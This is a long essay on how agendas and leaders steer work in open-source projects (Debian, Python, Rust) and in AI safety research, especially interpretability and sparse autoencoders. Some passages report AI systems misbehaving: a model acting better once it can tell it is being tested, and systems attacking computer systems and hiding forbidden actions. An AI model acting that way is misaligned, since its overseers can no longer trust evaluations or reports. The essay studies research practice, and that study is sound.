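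In the second phase, from 1997 to 1999, Debian's third leader organized the writing of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. It created a formal office for an elected project leader, who had very little power and still had to lead mainly by persuasion. The leader has to respect the developers' consensus and has no more say than anyone else over what goes into the software. Developers can overrule or remove the leader by a vote. One member described the leader as "just a normal developer, with a higher soap-box". A separate technical committee settles disputes about code, but three-quarters of its members must agree before it can overrule a developer.

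The third phase, from 1999 to 2003, was a period of experiment. Even after their trouble with the second leader, developers never elected a candidate who promised to leave them alone. Nor did they elect anyone who ran mainly as a manager of technical work. The winners in 1999 and 2002 offered a vision for the project, while those in 2000 and 2001 promised to improve its organization.

In the fourth phase, from 2003 to 2006, every winner described the leader's role as motivating volunteers and uniting them around shared goals. The average share of candidates' platforms devoted to organizational matters rose from 37 percent in 1999 to 73 percent in 2006. In 2006, some developers tried to remove the leader through the constitution's procedure and lost.

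O'Mahony and Ferraro also compared Debian's leadership team as of 2003, which included the elected leader, the technical committee and several appointed managers, with the rest of a group of 815 developers. A typical team member maintained 11 software packages, hardly more than the typical developer's 9. But about 412 people used the team member's packages, compared with 35 for the typical developer's. Team members had also met an average of 43 other developers in person, while the average for all developers was below 10. Debian has records of these meetings because developers check each other's identity documents before vouching for the digital keys they use to sign messages.

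In a statistical model that included all these factors, people were more likely to be on the team if their packages were widely used or if they had met more colleagues. Each additional colleague was associated with about 5.6 percent higher odds. People who maintained more packages had lower odds when the other factors were equal. O'Mahony and Ferraro concluded that building the organization had come to matter for leadership alongside technical work.

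The model is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. The averages imply that only eight of the 815 developers were on the team, which is very few for a model with seven explanatory factors. Some managers held their posts indefinitely, so they may have met people because they were already leaders. But the change in the election platforms is separate evidence for the same conclusion. O'Mahony and Ferraro also cite a study of the group that sets internet standards. There, technical contributions mattered up to a point, after which working with high-status colleagues was a better predictor of leadership.

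Debian's rules seem to have taken fairly little effort to run. Developers used general resolutions, the votes that can overrule a leader, only five times in eight years. But election turnout fell from between 51 and 60 percent in the early years to 43 percent later.

### Python without its founder

The founder of Python, a programming language, stayed in charge for much longer. Guido van Rossum released it in 1991 and had the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". Anyone could suggest a change by writing a Python Enhancement Proposal, or PEP, but he had the final say.

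PEP 572 proposed a new symbol, :=, for storing a value within a longer expression. Supporters thought it would save repetition, while opponents thought it would make programs harder to read. Van Rossum accepted the proposal in July 2018, after months of bitter argument, then gave up his role and declined to name a successor. He told colleagues that he never wanted to fight so hard for a proposal again and find that so many people despised his decisions.

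Python's core developers, who can change its official code, considered seven systems of government, ranging from a single new leader to no central authority. In December 2018 they voted for an elected council of five. No more than two members may work for the same employer, and the core developers can remove the council by a two-thirds vote. Under the rules, members should seek consensus and use their powers as little as possible. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council in early 2019 and left after one term.

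The new symbol still became part of Python in 2019, after the leadership changed. Van Rossum had enough authority to settle the question, but he faced hostility afterward. The five elected people who replaced him can at least share that burden. It is harder to tell whether they choose better features, because nobody knows what he would have decided about later proposals.

### Early leaders in growing wikis

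Debian and Python may be unusual, since both had enough committed members to write new rules when a leader left. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, a 2014 paper by Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, covers a much larger sample of 683 wikis, websites whose visitors can edit the pages. It tests the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that even democratic organizations come under the control of a small group as they grow.

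The evidence from the wikis mostly supported his view. On average, as a wiki grew, a small group present from the beginning kept the administrator positions and did more of the administrative work. Administrators also undid more of the edits by experienced contributors outside the group.

Some of those edits may have deserved it, and early members may keep their positions because nobody else wants the chores. Still, the results suggest that letting everybody take part does not stop a few people from gaining control. They also complicate Freeman's remedy, because the same people kept the wiki administrator roles even though those roles are formal and visible. Debian had nine leaders in 13 years, so regular elections may do more than formal titles alone to keep the same people from staying in charge.

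### Rust's project goals

Choosing leaders does not settle what a project will work on. The developers of Rust, another programming language, publish a list of priorities called "project goals". The Rust Project says that a company's leaders would set goals and assign employees to them, but that its own goals must start with someone who wants to do the work. A contributor or a company proposes a goal and promises the necessary time or money, and the relevant team decides whether to accept it. If the goal needs more than routine help, a team member called a champion agrees to mentor the contributor and keep the work moving through review.

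A team that accepts a goal promises support and feedback, but not approval of the finished design. If the contributor can no longer do the work, the goal lapses unless somebody else takes over. Most priority lists in health and conservation have no such arrangement.

Rust's organizers have adjusted the program over time. It began in 2024 with 26 goals, and by that November contributors had completed one, according to the Rust Project's *Call for proposals* (2024). The first half of 2025 had 40 goals, including three flagships, the goals the project expects to have the most impact. *Project goals for 2025H2* (Matsakis, 2025) explains that these flagships were multiyear programs, which made progress hard to see. For the second half of the year, the organizers therefore split them into more specific goals under four themes. There were 41 goals in total, 13 of them flagships. The organizers were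 running late, so contributors had only about the last three months of the year to work on them.

The Rust Project (2026) published the outcomes in May 2026. Five goals had no final status, but all five were on the 2026 list.

| Outcome | All 41 goals | The 13 flagships |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 4 | 0 |
| Partly completed | 2 | 0 |
| Continued into 2026 | 20 | 9 |
| Replaced by related 2026 goals | 6 | 1 |
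| No final status, but on the 2026 list | 5 | 1 |
| Not completed | 4 | 2 |

About three-quarters of the goals carried on in some form. No flagship goal was completed, but that looks worse than it is because the flagships were large pieces of work. One was a replacement for the part of Rust's compiler that checks which operations each type of data supports, and developers had been writing it since late 2022. By contrast, one of the four completed goals was to write a charter for the team behind Rust's documentation tool. Judging the program by its completion rate would reward contributors for choosing small tasks.

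The project's own labels could also mislead an evaluator. In another report, the Rust Project marked 14 of 16 goals "Will not complete". By the May count, contributors had finished two of those 14, partly finished two more, and replaced six with related goals. The other four had ended without being completed or replaced. One of these had lacked funding, and another later returned to the list with a new person in charge.

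### Goals that nobody leads

The project switched to annual goals for 2026 and began with 66. By late November the list had grown to 90, according to the Rust Project's *Reference*. Two of these goals had a tick beside them and two had a cross. One tick was for the "never type", which describes computations that never produce a value. The Rust Project (2026) announced that the type became a permanent part of the language that month, after ten years and five failed attempts. The goal may have helped finish it, but the decade of earlier work must have helped too.

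Ten of the 90 goals had the words "Help Wanted" in place of a leader's name. The Rust Project sets aside a mentor and some of its teams' time for such goals, so a volunteer can expect plenty of support, but this has not always attracted a leader. One of the ten, which would let programmers mark which outside code a package uses only internally, also had nobody in charge on the project's list for the second half of 2025. Another was to protect Rust's public collection of packages from attackers who plant malicious code in it. Five people had agreed to champion this goal for their teams, but nobody was leading it. It looks like a neglected direction by the project's own standard, since several teams had agreed that it deserved their time.

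Enthusiasm from influential developers does not guarantee that someone will keep leading the work. In April 2026, members of the language's design team discussed a way to reach individual parts of a data structure through custom pointers. One wrote "I adore this!" and others were nearly as pleased. By late November, the developer who had been leading the work was no longer listed as its leader, and the project was seeking help with it.

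Rust's list of goals is weak evidence that the project's leaders persuaded anyone to change direction. Contributors propose their own goals, so much of the list describes work they already intended to do. The project tells them that they do not need a goal to proceed. One contributor who completed a goal in 2025 did not renew it for 2026, but said he would continue the remaining work.

The list probably has more influence over which work gets reviewed. Reviewers are scarce, and one contributor reported in February 2026 that his code was delayed partly because it was waiting for them. In the original list for 2026, 39 people shared 92 champion roles, and six of them held 41. These six can strongly influence which proposals move forward, but they cannot assign anyone to write the code.

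Comparing accepted proposals with rejected ones, which the project also publishes, could help measure this influence, much like comparing priorities that made a top ten with those that narrowly missed it. But the teams rejected proposals for lack of resources or agreement, so many of those proposals would probably have progressed more slowly anyway.

The program also creates the kind of administrative work that critics of formal structure worry about. Contributors have to write proposals and regular updates, and champions have to track them. In a survey described in *Project Goals Program Update* (2025), 13 of 16 respondents wanted the program to continue, though people who disliked it may not have answered. The following spring, some people questioned whether the public progress reports were useful at all, according to the Rust Project's *Program management update april 2026* (2026).

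### What carries over to science

Researchers do not need a maintainer's permission, because a field has no official version that everyone must share. A scientist can send a rejected paper to another journal or post it online. But researchers still depend on reviewers to get into good journals, on funders for the money to continue, and on readers to take up their results. No single reviewer or funder has a maintainer's power over a whole field, but if most of them agree on what matters, a dissenter may be little better off than a programmer whose code the maintainers have refused.

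Dissent is also harder in science. A programmer can fork a project, copying all of it in minutes, but a scientist who leaves a popular direction cannot copy the laboratory, the grant or the skills of former colleagues. Research that relies on shared code and data comes closest to allowing forks.

Software developers have stronger reasons to converge than most researchers do, because people who use a programming language want a version that will run everyone else's programs, while rival theories can coexist for decades. Developers also discover mistakes sooner, since they can often test a change within hours. Open source projects may therefore correct a leader's bad choice much faster than a research field could.

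Scientists could more easily borrow Rust's practice of adding an item to its priority list only after finding someone to do the work and someone to support it. Registered reports already work in a similar way. A journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the results whatever they are, which is a firmer promise than a Rust team makes. People compiling a list of research priorities could likewise ask researchers to commit to particular questions and reviewers to commit to helping them.

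A research agenda that listed only questions with volunteers would leave out the ones nobody wanted to work on, which may be the most neglected. The Rust project avoids this by keeping some goals on its list that nobody leads, although a mentor and a promise of support have not been enough to find a leader for all of them.

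## How agenda documents spread through AI safety

AI safety researchers try to prevent harm from accidents, misuse and AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended. They work in universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Since no single body assigns their problems, they use agenda documents to persuade each other which ones to work on.

### Four founding documents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published one of the earliest agenda documents in December 2014. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein looked for problems that people could not solve even with unlimited computing power. One was how a system should reason about mathematical claims it has not yet proved. Another was how to build a system that lets its operators correct it or shut it down, even when this would stop it from reaching its goal.

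A month later, thousands of people began signing an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit. The letter came with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The paper's topics ranged from unemployment and the law on self-driving cars to keeping control of very capable systems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was much narrower. It described five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, which is a negative side effect. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might shut its eyes, which is reward hacking. Its owner cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback, a problem the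 paper called scalable oversight. Safe exploration means trying new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The robot also needs robustness to distributional shift, because habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

Two of the six, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, joined Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini to write *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021.

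| Document | Main intended readers | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda (2014) | Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists | Reliable reasoning and decisions, tolerance of design errors, learning human values |
| Research Priorities (2015) | AI researchers of all kinds, economists and lawyers | Economic effects, law and ethics, verification, validity, security, control |
| Concrete Problems (2016) | Machine learning researchers | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift |
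| Unsolved Problems (2021) | Machine learning researchers in universities | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, hazards in the systems around AI |

### Turning a worry into an experiment

A student of machine learning could do little with MIRI's problems unless she also knew a good deal of logic. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gave her problems she could study by experiment. For example, she could train an agent to cross a small simulated room with a vase in it and count how often the vase broke. In 2017 a team at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of similar small tests covering four of the 2016 paper's five problems. The team already worked on safety, so the tests suggest that the paper influenced which problems safety researchers chose, but not that it recruited anyone new.

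In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made estimates that allow a rough test of the paper's wider effect. He scored research areas for how neglected they were in 2015, the year before the paper came out, and in 2020, and for how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. A score of 10 meant extreme neglect.

| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
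| Robustness to changed conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Agent foundations, MIRI's subject | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch's neglect scores don't suggest that the 2016 paper was the main reason safety research grew. If it had been, its five problems should have gained more attention than the problems it left out. But the score for interpretability, which the paper left out, fell as much as the score for robustness and more than the score for side effects, both of which it included. Critch thought robustness had never been very neglected, because companies need products that keep working when conditions change. He credited the growth of AI safety with some of the progress on robustness, but only within reinforcement learning. Much of the work on distributional shift also predated the paper and went by names such as domain adaptation,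 so some of the later growth may have been relabelling. The scores are one person's impressions, though, and a count of papers might show a different pattern.

MIRI's agenda seems to have drawn in few outsiders. Critch estimated that MIRI's small staff produced about half of the world's progress on agent foundations and that academic work had hardly grown. MIRI could hire people to work on its agenda, so even that half is weak evidence that the agenda persuaded people. Critch still valued this kind of theory and gave an example of why small risks matter. If people carry out a million operations with AI systems and want even a 55 percent chance that none ends in disaster, each operation has to be about 99.99994 percent safe, assuming the risks are independent, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55.

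### What the new wording left out

Restating a worry as a machine learning problem also meant leaving parts of it out. Critch complained that most alignment research was about getting one AI system to do what one person wants. He doubted that this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe when many people and companies run systems that affect each other. Researchers often treat the simple case as a stepping stone to the harder one, but Critch pointed out that people building more capable AI had said much the same about safety.

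Researchers sometimes deliberately left their main reasons out of these documents. In a companion post to the 2021 paper, Hendrycks explained that much of its academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. The post covered many of the same problems and included those reasons. Someone who read only the paper could therefore take up a problem without knowing its intended purpose, and might later drift towards a version that no longer served it.

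The problems that researchers were easiest to persuade to work on also had an advantage. Hendrycks thought that honest AI would soon become less neglected because machine learning researchers readily accepted that a model's outputs should be faithful. Only a handful of people were studying how to make AI systems averse to gaining power, and nobody was working on using AI to do moral philosophy, although the post rated all three problems equally important. If honesty research then grew, Hendrycks had at least partly predicted the growth, because the post's reason for expecting it did not depend on anyone reading the paper.

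### An agenda for looking inside networks

Interpretability is the best case for following one agenda from beginning to end, because its leaders published both their recommendations and their later doubts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will do.

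In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying features, the properties of an input that a network detects, and circuits, the connections that combine features into new ones. In one image model, neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels fed into a neuron for cars. The following year, a team at Anthropic extended the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The team compared the work to turning a finished program back into readable source code (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). They hoped the work would explain safety problems in existing models and help people anticipate them in future ones.

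Neel Nanda, who worked on that paper and now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, turned the approach into a priority list at the end of 2022. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* sorts the problems into nine categories, including tiny language models, image models and how circuits form during training. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said he was partly advertising the list, and his main goal was to get people excited about at least one of its areas.

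He supported it with examples that a beginner could copy. He had trained a very small network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations, which gives the remainder because a full turn ends where it began. When he deleted the parts that this explanation implied were unnecessary, the network sometimes did better. He also described induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier appearance of the current word and copying what came next. Researchers found them in models with two layers and then in models with 13 billion parameters, so work on a tiny model could reveal something about a large one.

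Readers soon began coordinating their work on the list. One made a *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* to help people find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. An online tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. Kitcher's credit-seeking scientists need this information to spread out across problems.

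The spreadsheet and tracker are good evidence that people used the list, but weaker evidence that it made the field grow. Two years before Nanda published it, Critch had forecast that interpretability would go from fairly neglected to hardly neglected by 2030. The list's clearest effect was probably on what newcomers did after they became interested.

Nanda also had a more formal kind of influence. He mentors researchers through MATS, an independent program that matches newcomers with established scientists. Mentors help decide who gets a place and what they work on, so a paper from Nanda's group is not evidence that his arguments persuaded someone with no ties to him.

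### The rush to sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers had trouble interpreting neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over many neurons. If that is right, researchers have to separate the features before they can interpret them.

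A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to do this. It takes a list of numbers *x*, which records the activity at one point in the original network, and produces a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. It then uses *f* to build an approximation *x̂* of the original. In a standard version, training makes the quantity

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in the approximation, while the second penalizes using many entries at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry of *f* will stand for one readable concept.

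In October 2023, Anthropic reported promising results from using sparse autoencoders on a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. By the following spring, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic properties its two main goals. It announced these goals in an update that it said was inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. By early 2025, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, sparse autoencoders had been the hot topic in the field for a year and a half.

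One of the nine categories in Nanda's list covered superposition, but none was specifically about sparse autoencoders. A striking result from a respected laboratory seems to have influenced more people than the list's 200 carefully described problems, much as AlexNet's results had drawn people to neural networks.

The newcomers were not necessarily herding, since sparse autoencoders offered a solution to a problem that the whole field recognized, and researchers could share the trained versions. But researchers had little evidence of how useful the tool was. Most studies measured how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's internal activations, and few compared them with simpler methods on a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the promising studies each examined a single example in detail, and that there were surprisingly few negative results.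 Researchers could see how many colleagues were working on sparse autoencoders much more easily than they could tell whether the work was useful.

### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests to chatbots, a task people already wanted to do. The usual method is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the network's activity by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. The team expected a probe that used only a few entries from a sparse autoencoder to work better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

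They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The new examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a chatbot's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on these. A probe that used a single entry from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 entries fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

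The sparse autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its data, which it then removed. The linear probes might otherwise have learned those patterns, so the comparison was a little unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. They said their own results alone would not have justified this, but other teams had also found the tool disappointing for probing, for removing knowledge from models and for steering their behavior. Some of this evidence was not independent of the team. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the two lead authors of the other probing study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, did the work under Nanda's supervision at MATS. The agreement between that study and the team's own probing results is therefore weaker evidence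 than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though a shared mentor does not make the measurements wrong.

Others had already noticed the flaws DeepMind announced. Two months earlier, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a 29-author review with the same title as the tracker, had described what the field still had to solve. Smith and colleagues referred readers to it for a longer list of the tool's problems. Nanda co-wrote both the review and DeepMind's document.

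### The call to change course

In December 2025 the team went further and asked other researchers to follow it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven co-authors, gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering networks. It recommended starting from a problem that matters for safety, finding a task on current models that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest methods first. It also suggested reviewing exploratory projects after about two weeks and dropping those that showed no promise.

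Some researchers working on sparse autoencoders later thought that, in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, they had learned little about whether the tool would work, because they had been reducing a measure of error without knowing how low it had to be. They still considered the tool good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior had fallen to zero, but this was partly because the model could tell it was being tested. A team led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern of activity associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The most effective pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, without a sparse autoencoder.

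One commenter argued that asking how a project will pay off within ten years steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for. Nanda and his co-authors had already conceded that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they expected too many to do so because it is more enjoyable. They also admitted that they found it hard to tell whether complete reverse engineering was really overcrowded.

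Four days later, someone else posted *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Readers of the forum LessWrong gave it about as many points as they gave the DeepMind post, so the field did not simply adopt DeepMind's agenda.

The pragmatic approach also came partly from outside DeepMind, whose post thanks Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt, Buck Shlegeris and others for making many of the same points earlier. These critics influenced the leaders, who then had a much larger audience for the argument. A history that began in December 2025 would give the leaders too much of the credit.

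### How quickly others followed

Researchers seem to have adopted sparse autoencoders faster than they moved away from them. DeepMind's team made them its main subject within about six months of Anthropic's paper and lowered their priority almost a year after that. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later tested them on artificial data where the correct features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 percent of the features. This supported DeepMind's complaint about measuring success by approximation error.

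Yet work on sparse autoencoders continued. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new kind from the company's fellows program, and in November *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) used a closely related tool to study GPT-2. DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of these tools, three weeks after calling for a change of course.

These examples help explain why researchers stayed, though they don't show what share of the field had moved on. Informational cascades break easily, so researchers who stay after several negative results probably have reasons other than following their peers. Here they had shared tools, and even the critics endorsed one use, exploratory discovery. Smith and colleagues also acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix next year.

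A useful new tool can still spread quickly, because trying one takes a few weeks, while abandoning an old one can mean discarding years of work. In 2026 Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. By October, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a LessWrong post had described an improved version, and an Anthropic fellow had combined that improvement with others.

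On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but over the past year had moved towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

This came almost exactly a year after DeepMind's call, but the timing is weak evidence about which team was leading. Lindsey gave other reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Both developments would have pushed the team in the same direction even if DeepMind had published nothing. The two teams were also influencing each other.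 Lindsey had commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, which used his team's work as its main example.

### A founder's second thoughts

A month before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata, one of the field's founders, had questioned why it needed sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* had illustrated superposition with a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata wrote that it was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that as far as he knew nobody had published a second. He now thinks that nothing in the network was reading a hidden car feature from those neurons.

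He also blames the design of the image model they were studying. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense at the time. After he made ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them did. When he counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of the neurons he examined in a modern language model have one main job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree that the belief that neurons were unreadable led much of the field to study learned features instead.

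If Cammarata is right, a few early examples sent many researchers on a detour, and they all made the same mistake because they had read the same essay. The effect would resemble that of the 1954 study that discouraged most doctors from looking for bacteria in the stomach. Cammarata says that his alternative explanation first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper and that people then forgot it.

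Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. There is also evidence for superposition beyond that circuit, since later researchers deliberately produced the effect in tiny networks. Cammarata and his co-authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so other groups will need to check the result. In an early reply, testingthewaters found the work well thought through but regretted that nobody could tell whether it applied to leading companies' private models.

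The essay soon attracted the attention of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI had been discussing partnering with Goodfire or buying the company, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If OpenAI pays for more research on neurons, a later rise in papers on the subject will partly reflect that funding.

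### Agendas with money behind them

Money has been involved almost from the beginning. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, just after its open letter, and that summer the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. Counting the papers that followed can't separate the effect of the letter's arguments from that of the grants.

Three agendas published in the first half of 2025 show how closely persuasion and formal power had become connected. In January, Anthropic's alignment researchers recommended research directions to people outside the company, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In February, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas and expected to spend about $40 million. In May, the Singapore Consensus set out the priorities of more than 100 participants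 from 11 countries for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release.

Open Philanthropy could pay people to follow its advice. Students who hoped for a job or fellowship at Anthropic had a reason to read its recommendations closely, even though they weren't binding. The Singapore meeting had no research budget of its own, but its participants included people from leading companies and government institutes, who could act on the priorities at their own organizations.

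All three documents encouraged interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings. The topic was already popular by then, so its later growth would not show that any of them caused it. The applications Open Philanthropy received could provide a better test. If most of the winners had already been working on the topics they proposed, the grants mainly funded existing plans. If many had come from other subjects, and similar applicants who narrowly missed out went back to those subjects, the money probably changed what people worked on.

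Regulators can also create demand for research. Critch thought the most useful thing a computer scientist could do was to anticipate regulators' demands and start working out how to meet them, because companies find it harder to call a rule impossible once someone has shown how to comply with it.

In September 2026, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a research agenda called *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that many proposed regulations require developers to assess the risks their systems pose to society, although nobody has settled how to calculate those risks. They reviewed five research traditions, including cybersecurity and engineers' methods for estimating accident risk. They also compared a modeling approach that estimates the risk of particular scenarios with one that uses a network of linked probabilities to decide how much risk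 should trigger action. After a workshop with 22 experts, they set out open questions about what a model should cover, how to combine different kinds of evidence and how to check the results.

It is too early to look for an effect, and it will be hard to identify one later. Companies that have to assess their risks will probably pay for this research whether or not they have read the agenda, so the agenda may turn out to have predicted the growth rather than caused it. Some of the growth may also be existing work under a new name, since SaferAI already evaluates AI models and the agenda calls for more independent evaluation. The questions raised at the workshop but left out of the final agenda would be a useful comparison if SaferAI published them now, before anyone knows which ones researchers will take up.

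## Which AI safety directions get the papers and which are neglected

Interpretability gets more conference papers than any other direction in AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 761 (34.9 percent) were mainly about interpretability. Another 19.3 percent were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and 18.2 percent were about alignment training, which changes a model so that it behaves as its developers intend. The other 16 topics made up the remaining 28 percent.

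To get these figures, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the conferences' main tracks. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. In a second pass, a model dropped papers that treated safety as a side issue and gave each of the rest one main topic. When Silva and Oduro repeated this on a sample with an unrelated model, it put 85 percent of papers in the same broad group of topics.

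The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 to 33 percent, though the number of papers increased from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent because the rest of the field grew much faster, while its own count went from six papers to about eight.

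Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about the catastrophic risks that feature most in public arguments for AI safety. Fourteen dealt with scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 with testing for dangerous capabilities, and one with biological weapons. The other two were about control, which means getting useful work from an AI system safely even if it tries to subvert its operators. The true amount of relevant work is larger, partly because some papers could fit other categories. A paper on tricking a model into giving weapons advice, for example, could count as red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also excluded the conferences' datasets and benchmarks tracks, where researchers often publish evaluations.

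### Where to draw the boundary

The results depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro included interpretability research that gives general insight into models, even if it tested only toy ones, but excluded most work on making image classifiers robust. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used a broader definition to review 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior by AI systems, and included the few papers directly about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues ordinary safety engineering and is much wider than existential risk. But "robust" was one of their search terms, which helps explain why they found so much research on robustness.

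Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also used a broad definition of safety. When Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, the first language model put only 27 percent in safety, with 31 percent in reliability and 32 percent in general machine learning. The same research can therefore make a topic look crowded in one count and almost empty in another.

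### The divide between safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, usually from systems already in use. To see how often they work with safety researchers, Roytburg and Miller identified 6,442 papers on AI ethics or safety from 12 conferences and linked researchers who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 percent of the links joined two researchers from the same field.

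The share of links that stayed within the field was lower for each field taken separately, at 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics, because a link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers the share in both. Together, the three percentages imply about 77 links between ethics researchers and 36 between the two fields for every 100 links between safety researchers. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of all links would have stayed within one field.

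A few authors connect safety and ethics researchers who have never worked together, mostly because those few have many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 percent of authors accounted for 88.1 percent of the shortest co-authorship paths between the fields, and they concluded that exchange depends on a handful of brokers. However, the figure was still 86.4 percent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so nearly all of the concentration would occur in a field with no divide. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random.

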